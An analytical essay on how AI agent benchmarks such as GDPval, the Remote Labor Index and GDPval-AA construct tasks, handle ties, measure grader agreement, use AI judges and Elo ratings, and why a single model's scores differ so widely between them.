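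About 5% of the tasks also assume a date that has passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as a forecast. A model that searches the web today can read what happened, while the professional who wrote the comparison deliverable had to predict it. Both problems get worse with time, but dead links make tasks harder while hindsight makes them easier. A small part of a rise in GDPval's score between two dates may therefore be due to the passage of time.

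The other two sets have less trouble with this. APEX-Agents switches web search off and puts all the necessary files in the world. The Remote Labor Index allows web access, but keeps 230 of its 240 projects private and blocks domains where some of the human deliverables appear. Brand and Burnham point out that a blocklist can miss copies on archives and other sites. Keeping most projects private also means that outsiders can examine only ten and must trust the team's description of the rest.

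### Tasks that models are meant to fail

Test authors often make tasks harder on purpose. Vidgen and colleagues let the experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks "adversarially iterate", meaning the experts could run GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro on a draft and revise it in response. Harder tasks are useful because if every model scores 95%, the test cannot show which is best or whether the next one has improved.

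But after hardening, the score no longer measures the share of ordinary work a model can do. Suppose a model can do 70 of 100 ordinary assignments. A test author keeps the 30 it failed and throws out 65 of the 70 it passed. The model now scores 5 out of 35, or 14%. Another author who kept more of the easy tasks could get any score up to 70% from the same model.

Dropping easy tasks also exaggerates progress. If next year's model can do 85 of the original 100, including half of the 30 hard ones, it scores 20 out of 35 on the hardened set, or 57%. Its score has quadrupled, but the amount of ordinary work it can do has grown by only about a fifth. Rewriting easy tasks instead of dropping them has a similar effect, and a rewritten task may no longer resemble anything a client would ask for. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this happened in APEX-Agents.

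Hardening can even affect which model ranks first. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the models the test was hardened against, all scored about 18% on the finished version. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which were outside that group, scored 24% and 23%. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, Flash used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Gemini 3 Pro, and Grok 4, also outside the group, scored 15%.

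*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) was designed to be hard. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, whose software links other companies' applications, and they started with workflows that customers had sent in with negative feedback on Zapier's AI agents. They took only the general pattern of each workflow, without customer data, and had AI models write tasks based on it. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent must check a spreadsheet to see which has priority, mark the other as rescheduled and post a summary on the messaging service Slack.

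When a task was too easy, Shepard and Salimans added irrelevant records, gave wrong entries names similar to those of the right ones, or wrote policies that overrode the obvious choice. They made the private tasks, which determine the leaderboard scores, even harder. To check that the tasks were still possible, they wrote hints about which functions to call. With those hints, even small models solved roughly 80% to 100% of the tasks.

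Because the benchmark's tasks are difficult, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 1.5% on it, but the model scored 97% on a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions. Neither number is the share of office automation that the model can do, because that depends on how common simple and difficult workflows are in real offices, which the benchmark does not measure.

The Remote Labor Index uses a milder form of the same selection. It excludes content writing and related categories partly because AI systems could already do many of those projects, so they score lower on it than they would on a sample of all freelance work. It did not drop individual projects in other categories for that reason.

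In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun and colleagues divide the tasks into tiers partly by difficulty. The "Near-Term" tier contains workflows that current agents can partly complete, and the "Last-Exam" tier contains the hardest tasks, of which most agents pass none. The average pass rate on the hardest tier is below 1%, largely because its tasks were chosen for being hard. The "Full-Spectrum" tier, with at least one task from each of the 55 fields, is closer to a sample of digital work, though it gives small fields as much weight as large ones.

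OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Shepard and Salimans built AutomationBench from tasks that were difficult for earlier models, so Astra can almost certainly do more than 41.4% of ordinary Zapier workflows, but we can't tell how much more from the score.

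## Grading by human experts

A program can check whether an agent rescheduled the right meeting, but a person has to read a legal brief or watch an advertisement to judge its quality. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, human graders compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's. The graders in the two tests answer different questions, so the scores mean different things.

### One comparison in GDPval

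The concierge task mentioned earlier is to make a PDF guide to booking a golf club's accommodation, using two Word files, one listing the steps and one containing screenshots. The expert who wrote the task makes one PDF, and GPT-5 makes another from the same request and files. A second expert from the occupation then receives the request, the files and both PDFs without labels. This grader decides whether GPT-5's version is better than, as good as, or worse than the human's, and writes down the reasons.

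In blind pairwise grading, the grader picks the better of two documents without knowing who or what produced each one, so no scoring scale is needed. The method also has no maximum score. If models come to beat the experts every time, Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human deliverable with a stronger model's work and continuing the comparisons.

In the original paper, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average. Even at one hour each, grading one model would take one person almost a full working year, which is the main reason for using AI judges instead. The repetition reduces the effect of one lucky draft or one strict grader, but each occupation still has only five tasks. As of February 2026, Brand and Burnham could not find out how many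 people graded the models tested after that paper.

### The "reasonable client" in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses three evaluators per project, a mix of trained workers and subject experts. They read the brief, open the input files, and compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, taking the point of view of a reasonable client. Each then chooses one of three verdicts:

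1. The AI's work satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's or is much worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and its overall quality is higher than the freelancer's.

The majority decides the verdict, and verdicts 2 and 3 count towards the automation rate. The team first tried grading each project against a list of specific criteria, but gave this up because a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

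Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which deliverable is the freelancer's, because it serves as their reference. An evaluator who expects poor work from an AI system may look harder for faults in it. The team rechecked every AI deliverable that evaluators had passed, but *Remote Labor Index* describes no such check of the failures. The best agent's original score of 2.5% was six projects out of 240, so if evaluators had wrongly rejected 2% of the other 234, the true rate would have been about 4.5%.

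Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging each project, while freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours to complete one. Eleven minutes is long enough to notice that a video lasts eight seconds when the client asked for eight minutes, and many early failures were of this kind. It may be too short to notice one misplaced wall in a floor plan. The team expects evaluators to disagree more as deliverables become more complex, and suggests using more experienced evaluators and longer sessions.

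### What ties do to parity

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) described the model as the company's first to perform "at or above a human expert level", because it beat or tied the professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. In round numbers, GPT-5.2 won 50%, tied 21% and lost 29%.

A poster by Patwardhan and colleagues for the ICLR conference draws the line for parity in quality at 50% of wins plus ties. That is correct only if graders never call a tie. Suppose two equally good workers tie in a fraction *t* of comparisons. Each wins half of the rest, so each one's wins-or-ties rate is:

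*t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2

With 21% ties, this gives 60.5%. If ties count as wins, a model that won 35% of comparisons, tied 21% and lost 44% would score 56% and pass the 50% line, even though graders preferred the human's work more often than the model's.

The same correction works for the other ways of counting ties:

| How ties count | GPT-5.2's score | Score of an equally good worker |
|---|---|---|
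| As successes (wins or ties) | 71% | 60.5% |
| As failures (clear wins only) | 50% | 39.5% |
| As half a win | 60.5% | 50% |
| Not at all (ties left out) | 63% | 50% |

The correction cuts GPT-5.2's lead from 21 points to about 10, but it doesn't overturn OpenAI's claim, because GPT-5.2 is still ahead in every row. OpenAI also published a "no ties" score of 61.0%, which is close to the score GPT-5.2 would get if each tie counted as half a win.

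The parity line varies with each model's tie rate. GPT-5 tied in only 3% of its comparisons, which puts parity at about 52%. OpenAI does not explain why ties became much more common with GPT-5.2. Better models may match the experts more often, or the graders may have had different instructions. The formula should use the tie rate between two equally skilled professionals, but nobody has published one for GDPval, so 60.5% is an estimate.

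Whether a tie counts as a success depends on the definition being tested. A tie fails the charter's "outperform" standard, under which GPT-5.2's 49.8% of clear wins falls just short of half, but a tie with a competent professional meets Nilsson's standard of "acceptably performed". Brand and Burnham prefer to count wins plus ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human's answer. For example, two correct quotes for the same equipment will look much alike. However, Epoch AI, which published their review, shows clear wins by default on its own GDPval chart.

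The formula doesn't apply to the Remote Labor Index. Its second verdict covers any work that satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did, so an equally good freelancer might pass on nearly every project, and the score at parity could be close to 100%. Nobody has tested this by having a second freelancer redo the projects.

### How often graders agree

Agreement between GDPval's graders averaged 71%, with partial credit when one grader called a tie and the other did not. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a preference for either side count as half an agreement.

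Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two graders who gave verdicts at random, in the proportions GPT-5 received (about 36% wins, 3% ties and 61% losses), would still agree 53% of the time. The graders' 71% is therefore less than two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a fraction statisticians call kappa. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for companies that test AI systems on their own work, accepts a measure only if its kappa is at least 0.6. Below that, the company has to rewrite the grading criteria. It also has a third grader settle disagreements.

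GDPval's kappa would be somewhat under 0.4 by this calculation. This is approximate because the 71% agreement rate covers several models with different proportions of wins. Patwardhan and colleagues also consider the usual agreement statistics a poor fit for verdicts ordered from worse to better, though giving half credit for ties already accounts for the order.

Disagreement between graders makes scores less certain, and the errors behind it also pull scores towards 50%. More comparisons of the same kind do not remove this bias. Suppose one deliverable in each pair is truly better and every grader picks it with the same probability. If two graders agree 71% of the time, that probability is about 82%. A model whose work was worse on every task would then still win 18% of its comparisons, and a model that was better on every task would win only 82%. Taking the majority of three verdicts on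 each deliverable, as the Remote Labor Index does, would cut the error rate from 18% to about 9%.

Real graders don't err at a constant rate. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, less than the 18% it would have won if they did, and agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from an expert's. For close pairs there may be no right answer, since two good lawyers can prefer different briefs. Still, some of the newest scores may be near the maximum possible with this kind of grading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that the model won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, and part of the remaining 15% could be the graders' mistakes.

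The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this figure gives little information about whether they agree on which projects succeed. Evaluators reject almost everything, and two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. A separate exercise, in which evaluators chose between two AI deliverables or called them equal, gives a better indication. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and made opposite choices only 5.9% of the time.

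Expert graders can also fail to agree at all. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study, experts rated AI-written plans for a lung cancer analysis. Some of the plans came from agents with added instructions for the task. On average, the gap between two experts' scores for the same plan was larger than the gap between these plans and the rest. Possible causes listed in the study are vague rating instructions, too little training of the raters and real ambiguity in the plans. Having graders practise on the same examples first could reduce the first two.

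### Recognisable style and file format

A comparison is blind only if the grader can't guess which deliverable is the AI's. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but did not change style or content. They note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognises the AI's work could mark it down out of resentment or up out of admiration, and nobody knows which is more common. Researchers could get some idea by asking graders to guess which deliverable was the AI's, then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed right with those of the others.

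The type of file also makes a large difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists win rates from a chart in the GDPval paper:

| Deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also won 46% of the time with PDFs and 48% with PowerPoint slides. The Decoder thinks graders probably respond to layout, so a model can gain points with a neat design even if the content is no better. This fits Patwardhan and colleagues' finding that Claude did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, with Claude scoring higher overall. PDFs, spreadsheets and the "other" formats make up more than 80% of the deliverables, so a model's overall score depends mostly on how well it does on those.

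Differences between the tasks may also explain the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks differ from other tasks in the occupations they come from and the work they involve. Writing a delicate email to a client may be harder for a model than filling in a spreadsheet. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving graders the same content in a plain version and a designed one, but the GDPval paper contains no such experiment.

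Even if layout does sway graders, this is not clearly an error, since a client who pays for slides wants them to look good. But graders may give appearance more weight than the eventual user would, because a bad layout is easier to notice than a wrong figure on the ninth sheet of a workbook. According to Brand and Burnham, it is unclear what OpenAI does to make its graders think like a paying customer and look past superficial qualities.

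### How bad the losses are

The win rate counts a loss the same way whether the model's report lacked a helpful detail or recommended fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's and asked other experts from the same occupations how serious each failure was.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis | About 3% |
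| Bad | Unfit for use, but not dangerous | About 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the human's was stronger | About 48% |
| Model better | The new expert disagreed with the first grader | About 23% |

GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If these ratings hold for all of its losses, about 18% of its deliverables were bad or catastrophic, including nearly 2% that were catastrophic. The other 82% would be usable, but only 39% matched or beat the expert's work. Much of the difference comes from work that is acceptable but subpar. The Remote Labor Index has no clear place for such work, because its first verdict is for deliverables a client would reject and its second is for deliverables as good as the freelancer's.

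The 82% is based on the assumption that every GPT-5 deliverable that won or tied was usable, but an unusable one could have won or tied if the human's was also bad.

The second group of experts reviewed only GPT-5's losses and thought it should have won 23% of them. Counting those as wins would raise its wins-or-ties rate from 39% to 53%, but this would overstate its score, because the experts would also have overturned some wins had they reviewed them. If they had overturned 23% of the wins and ties too, the rate would be 44%. Patwardhan and colleagues take the 23% to be roughly what the graders' ordinary level of disagreement would produce.

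A catastrophic failure rate of one in 55 may be tolerable for drafts that somebody checks but unacceptable for prescriptions. To judge whether it counts against the model, a tester would also need the rate for professionals, who make dangerous mistakes too. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't run the same study on the human deliverables.

### Which human the AI has to beat

In GDPval, the human is one experienced, carefully selected professional, who also wrote the task. OpenAI calls these people "top industry professionals". The professional knew exactly what the request meant, and probably improved the deliverable after reviewers commented on the task. In the Remote Labor Index, the human is one freelancer who sold a sample of past work.

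Neither gives a percentile of skilled adults, which the levels of Morris and colleagues require. A win rate would equal an average percentile if the people who did the human work were a random sample of their occupation and the graders made no mistakes. Even then, systems with very different abilities could have the same average. Suppose one system writes better briefs than half of all lawyers in every case, and another writes better briefs than every lawyer in half of the cases and worse briefs than every lawyer in the rest. If each case has one lawyer to compare against, both systems win about half of their comparisons. Using five lawyers per case would show the difference, because the first system would typically beat two or three of them each time, while the second would beat all five or none.

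Having several professionals complete each task would also settle some of the uncertainties above. If testers included a second professional's deliverable among the unlabelled ones, they could measure how often two experts tie, and so what score counts as parity. They could also measure how often a professional's work is unfit for use and how much a model's score depends on who wrote the task.

At the mean value of $398 per task that Patwardhan and colleagues estimated, one more professional attempt at all 220 public tasks would cost about $88,000 before grading. Some smaller tests have collected several expert attempts per task, and they combine them differently. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of video editing, had three editors each complete a selection of its 100 tasks and used the median score. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests the ability to choose good research experiments, has at least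 two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt.

The win rate that counts as parity depends on whether a system is compared with the median of three workers or the better of two. If nobody ties, a worker exactly as good as the others will beat the median of three in half of the tasks but the better of two in only a third. A system that wins 40% of the time is therefore below parity under the first rule and above it under the second.

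Testers also disagree about whom to recruit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. That suits testing general mental abilities, but few people in such a sample could write a contract, so a model could reach a high percentile on legal work without matching an ordinary lawyer. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes that every AI score correspond to a proportion of the whole range of human performance, rather than a single point such as "expert". It cites a review that found small or convenience samples and missing margins of error in many human baselines.

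*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, reports no human pass rate. It argues that the rate would depend on people's experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work, and that no one choice of these conditions is the natural one. It defines a pass by what the work requires. That definition would fit Nilsson's "acceptably performed", but testing the charter's "outperform humans" requires choosing which humans to compare against.

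## Grading by AI judges and rating scales

Having experts grade one model on GDPval would cost about $170,000. That assumes 1,980 comparisons at $86 each, which is Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate of the average cost of an expert's first review of a task, based on median wages. The real figure could be higher, because experienced professionals charge more than the median wage, or lower, because repeat reviews are probably quicker. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a tester who wants to score them all needs a cheaper method.

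Many testers use AI judges, models that grade deliverables in place of human experts. OpenAI trained a model to imitate its expert graders. In APEX-Agents, a model checks each answer against a list of facts. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses AI judges to choose between the work of two other models.

### OpenAI's trained grader

OpenAI based its grader on GPT-5 and trained it to make the same comparisons as the experts. The grader's verdicts matched an expert's 65.7% of the time, while two experts matched each other 70.8% of the time.

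The automated grader agrees with experts five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other. Because graders would agree about 53% of the time by chance alone, that gap is more than a quarter of the experts' agreement above chance.

An agreement rate also doesn't show which way the errors go. Suppose experts prefer a model's work in 40 of 100 comparisons, with no ties, and an automated grader disagrees with them in 34, for an agreement rate of 66%. The model's win rate according to the grader is 40% if the errors cancel out, 74% if they all favour the model, and 6% if they all go against it.

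Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which belong to the same family as the grader. This suggests that the grader's errors were not random. They connect the finding with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

The grader also has practical limits, which led Patwardhan and colleagues to exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks. It has no internet access, can run only Python code, and handles sounds other than speech poorly. It also lacks some fonts that the human experts used, so it can display their documents differently from how the experts saw them. This probably lowers the humans' grades more than the models', because OpenAI's models produced their files with the same software packages that the grader uses. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts and do not consider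 the automated grader a full substitute.

### Rubrics checked by a model

A rubric is a list of specific requirements that a grader checks one at a time. Each APEX-Agents task has a rubric of self-contained facts, and a model checks whether the answer gets them right. In the task about a company's price-earnings ratio, the most important fact is the ratio itself. Brand and Burnham think an AI judge is reasonable here because the facts are relatively objective and about 90% of the tasks ask for a text answer instead of a file. Answers aren't compared with a professional's work, so the score is the share of tasks done to the rubric's standard and doesn't show whether a model matches a professional.

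In Artificial Analysis's version of APEX-Agents, an attempt passes only if it satisfies every item in the rubric. Longer rubrics are therefore much harder to pass. The company applies a similar rule in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work whose rubrics have 44 to 90 criteria, with a median of 55. An agent that met each criterion 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 58% of tasks with 55 criteria. At 95% per criterion, it would pass 6%.

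The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly failed 1% of the criteria would reject 42% of flawless deliverables. Artificial Analysis has three judges grade every criterion in the legal test and also reports how often a deliverable misses only one or two criteria.

Rubrics can also be too lenient, because they only cover what their authors thought to list. In studies by the legal AI company Harvey, invented statements were one of the main reasons experts preferred one thorough answer over another. A memo could meet all 55 criteria and still describe a contract clause that doesn't exist. The current version of the test therefore gives zero to any deliverable with a serious invention. One model flags statements that may be false, and another checks each one against the case documents and can remove the flag. The check does not cover citations of case law, so it would miss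 an invented precedent.

AA-Briefcase, the company's test of longer office projects, has a similar gap. Its rubric judge receives the deliverable but not the source files it cites. The judge is instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, so a convincing but made-up citation would pass.

### A judge for the Remote Labor Index

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, contains the most informative test of an AI judge. The judge, built for the Remote Labor Index, is a frontier AI agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications. It inspects them as a client would and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work.

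The team calibrated the judge on four earlier systems: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of these systems' projects, and the team adjusted a single pass mark until the judge passed about the same share overall. The team then ran the judge with the same pass mark on two newer models.

| System | Human evaluators | AI judge | Judge's rate ÷ human rate |
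|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems, combined | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

Human evaluators passed 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, and the AI judge passed 43. For Opus 4.8, the humans passed 20 and the judge passed 45. Other reasonable pass marks gave similar results, with the judge's pass rate roughly 3 times the human rate for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 times for Opus 4.8.

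The judge was much better at ranking the systems. The rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. To get a correlation this high, the judge only had to score the two new models well above the rest. Its scores for those two models were two projects apart, while the human evaluators' scores were five apart.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because judging these projects requires the same skills as doing them. To check a 3D model, a judge has to open it in the right program, rotate it and look at the geometry, and current agents are weak at operating such software. One project asks for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and badly shaped. A judge that looked only at the picture would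 miss the problems with the model.

The newer agents' setup may have made this worse. The Center for AI Safety added a "worker-critic loop", in which a second AI agent reviews the deliverable and the first revises it until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The faults that remain after this review are more likely to be ones an AI reviewer misses. The Center for AI Safety doesn't draw this connection, and nobody has tested it.

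The human evaluators know which deliverable is the AI's, so they could also be too strict. But the judge can be right about GPT-5.5 only if the evaluators wrongly rejected at least 28 of the 225 projects they failed, or 12%. That seems like too many, though only a second group of evaluators could settle the question.

Dividing the judge's score by a fixed number would not solve the problem, because the share of human-rejected projects it passes differs between models. Assuming the judge passed every project that humans passed, it also passed about 12% of the GPT-5.5 projects and 11% of the Opus 4.8 projects that humans rejected, compared with at most about 3% for the four earlier systems. Correcting for the new rates would require people to grade the new models' projects.

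### How GDPval-AA turns comparisons into ratings

Artificial Analysis uses GDPval's 220 public tasks in its own test, GDPval-AA. It runs every model in the same scaffold, then gives a judge model the task, the reference files and two submissions, labelled A and B in random order, and the judge picks the better one. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro did all the judging. The submissions included no human work, so, as Brand and Burnham point out, the test could not produce a wins-or-ties rate against professionals.

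The results become Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The formula's 400-point scale is a convention from chess. Artificial Analysis seems to follow it, since the wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru gives an expected win rate of 67% for a 121-point lead, which matches the formula.

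Artificial Analysis uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each system has a strength, and its chance of beating another system is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths. It finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely, then converts their logarithms to the Elo scale to get the ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change the predictions, so one system's rating has to be fixed in advance as an anchor.

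In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 2, which set human performance at 1000 and replaced the single judge with a rotating panel. GPT-5.5 scored 1531, Opus 4.8 scored 1638 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1818. The company did not explain in the announcement how it placed human work on the scale.

The panel now consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Only one of them judges each comparison, so any bias a judge has towards its own company's models affects about a third of the verdicts instead of all of them. Rotation cannot remove a preference that all three judges share, and unlike a majority vote of the three, it does not make individual verdicts more reliable.

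The anchor has changed since June, and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* now fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1866 on this scale, which means an expected score of 82% against the DeepSeek model. A rating of 1000 still corresponds to human work only if Artificial Analysis took the 1600 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating on the earlier scale.

### GPT-5.5 against the human

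On the June scale, GPT-5.5 is 531 points above human performance, so the formula gives it an expected score of 95.5%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons when human experts graded them.

The gap is larger than it looks, because OpenAI's figure counts a tie as a full success and Elo counts it as half. If GPT-5.5 tied in 14% of its comparisons, as GPT-5.2 Pro did, its score would be about 78% when counting ties as half. That would be a lead of about 220 Elo points over the human instead of 531.

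Mistakes by the human graders could account for all of this. The experts' agreement rate implies that a grader picks the better deliverable 82% of the time. At that accuracy, a model that is truly better in 95.5% of cases would win only 79% of its comparisons, and the AI judges would be closer to the truth than the experts. But this is an upper estimate of the effect of grader mistakes, since experts probably err less on pairs where one deliverable is clearly better.

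Older models provide another check, though a rough one. According to systems-analysis.ru, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were rated 1769 and 1890 on the first GDPval-AA scale, about 245 points higher than on the June scale. If the same shift applies to human work, its rating on the old scale would be about 1245, and the formula then gives an expected score for any model with an old rating.

| Model | Wins or ties, human graders | Expected score from AI-judged ratings |
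|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 95% |

The first and last rows fit the idea that human mistakes pull scores towards 50%. The GPT-5 row does not. The AI judges put GPT-5 ahead of the professionals and the human graders put it well behind, but random mistakes cannot turn a winning model into a losing one.

One possible reason is that AI judges prefer work that resembles their own, as OpenAI's grader may have done. Another is that human-made files degrade more when a program converts them into text and images for the judge. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis also ran the models in different scaffolds, so the deliverables differed, and GPT-5 may have done better in Artificial Analysis's scaffold. The comparison also depends on the assumption that all ratings moved by the same amount between the two scales.

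Elo's way of combining results may also exaggerate the lead of the best models. After an initial round, Artificial Analysis mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because close matches are more informative. If it treats human work the same way, a model rated 1531 would rarely be compared with human work rated 1000, and its predicted score against that work would depend on a chain of other comparisons. Suppose model A beats the human 60% of the time, B beats A 75% of the time, and C beats B 75% of the time. These leads add up to 452 Elo points, so the formula predicts that C beats the human 93% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

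That prediction is right only if one number captures how good each competitor is. Suppose professionals always win on 15% of tasks, perhaps because those tasks need knowledge that no model has. Models could keep improving on the other tasks and beating one another, which would raise their ratings, but no model could win more than 85% of its comparisons with the professionals.

The best way to find out which explanation is right would be to have experts and the AI judges grade the same pairs of GPT-5.5 and human deliverables. The 84.9% would be too low if the experts disagreed mostly with one another, and the 95.5% would be too high if they agreed with one another but not with the judges.

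### Rankings, trends and levels

Rankings stay fairly stable when the judges change. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 121 points on the first GDPval-AA scale and by 107 on the June scale, although Artificial Analysis had changed the judges, the anchor and the number of steps an agent could take. Small differences are less reliable. The top three models on the v2.1 leaderboard have ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

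A ranking also depends on what the judges reward. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA but about 90 points above it on AA-Briefcase. AA-Briefcase rates analysis and presentation separately, and Astra did better than Sol on analysis but worse on presentation. A single verdict on which submission is better combines the two, so it can hide progress in one of them.

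AI judges can show that models are improving, but not reliably how fast. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI judge's pass rate rose about sixfold from the earlier systems to the two new models. The pass rate from human graders only about doubled for GPT-5.5 and grew to two and a half times the earlier rate for Opus 4.8. Elo ratings can also change when the model has not. According to systems-analysis.ru, Fable 5's rating fell from 1818 to about 1756 within weeks of the June launch. Testers should therefore compare only ratings from the same date.

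The definitions of AGI need an absolute level, such as the share of work on which a system outperforms people, and an AI judge cannot provide this without human help. It could still save much of the cost of human grading. For Opus 4.8, human evaluators could have removed every false pass by reviewing only the 45 projects that the judge passed, less than a fifth of the total. They would also have needed to grade a random sample of the other 195 to estimate how much acceptable work the judge had rejected.

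## What the scores show and how they depend on the agent's setup

Human graders rather than AI judges have scored leading models on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index since autumn 2025. The best score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months on GDPval, and from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.25% on the Remote Labor Index.

### The two series

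| Published | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o 12.5%, GPT-5 39.0%, Claude Opus 4.1 47.6% | |
| October 2025 | | Manus 2.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 70.9% | |
| February 2026 | | Opus 4.6 4.17% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 83.0% | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 84.9% | |
| July 2026 | | GPT-5.5 6.25%, Opus 4.8 8.33%, Fable 5 15.8% |

The 2025 scores for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 come from Patwardhan and colleagues. OpenAI published the later GDPval scores when it launched each model. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the freelance test results.

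Fable 5 has two published scores. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1%, based on the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators had judged when the US government restricted access to the model. That works out to 35 successes, and the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. The leaderboard now shows 15.8%, which fits 38 successes out of 240.

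The leaderboard seems to count the ten public projects, although Scale Labs writes that only the 230 private ones count. GPT-5.5's score of 6.25% is exactly 15 out of 240, and no whole number of successes out of 230 gives that figure. A model could have seen the public projects in training. Solving all ten would add 4.2 percentage points, two-thirds of GPT-5.5's score, but there is no evidence that any model gained from having seen them.

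Neither series includes the newest models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without a GDPval score, and Scale Labs' leaderboard, where the newest model is Fable 5, lacks both Astra and Opus 5.5. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Design work is a large part of the Remote Labor Index, so Astra would probably do better there than earlier OpenAI models, but nobody has published a result.

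Opus 4.6 had the top score on APEX-Agents, 30%, in February 2026. OpenAI's March announcement of GPT-5.4 included a testimonial that the model had taken the lead, but not its score.

### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

The gap between the two tests is older than GPT-5.5. Three OpenAI models have taken both, and two of them have also taken APEX-Agents.

| Model | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
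|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | about 18% | 1.67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 23% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | – | 6.25% |

The tests differ in how they define success, how long the work takes, where the tasks come from and what kind of file the agent must produce. Nobody has run an experiment that changes one of these while keeping the others fixed, but the published numbers make some explanations much more likely than others.

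Different definitions of success explain little of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores. GPT-5.5 would have had to pass 189 more projects on the Remote Labor Index to match its GDPval score, and the evaluators thought a reasonable client would reject all of them. Even the AI judge, which was too lenient, passed only 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects. If GDPval counted only clear wins, GPT-5.2 would still score 50%, twenty times its score on the Remote Labor Index.

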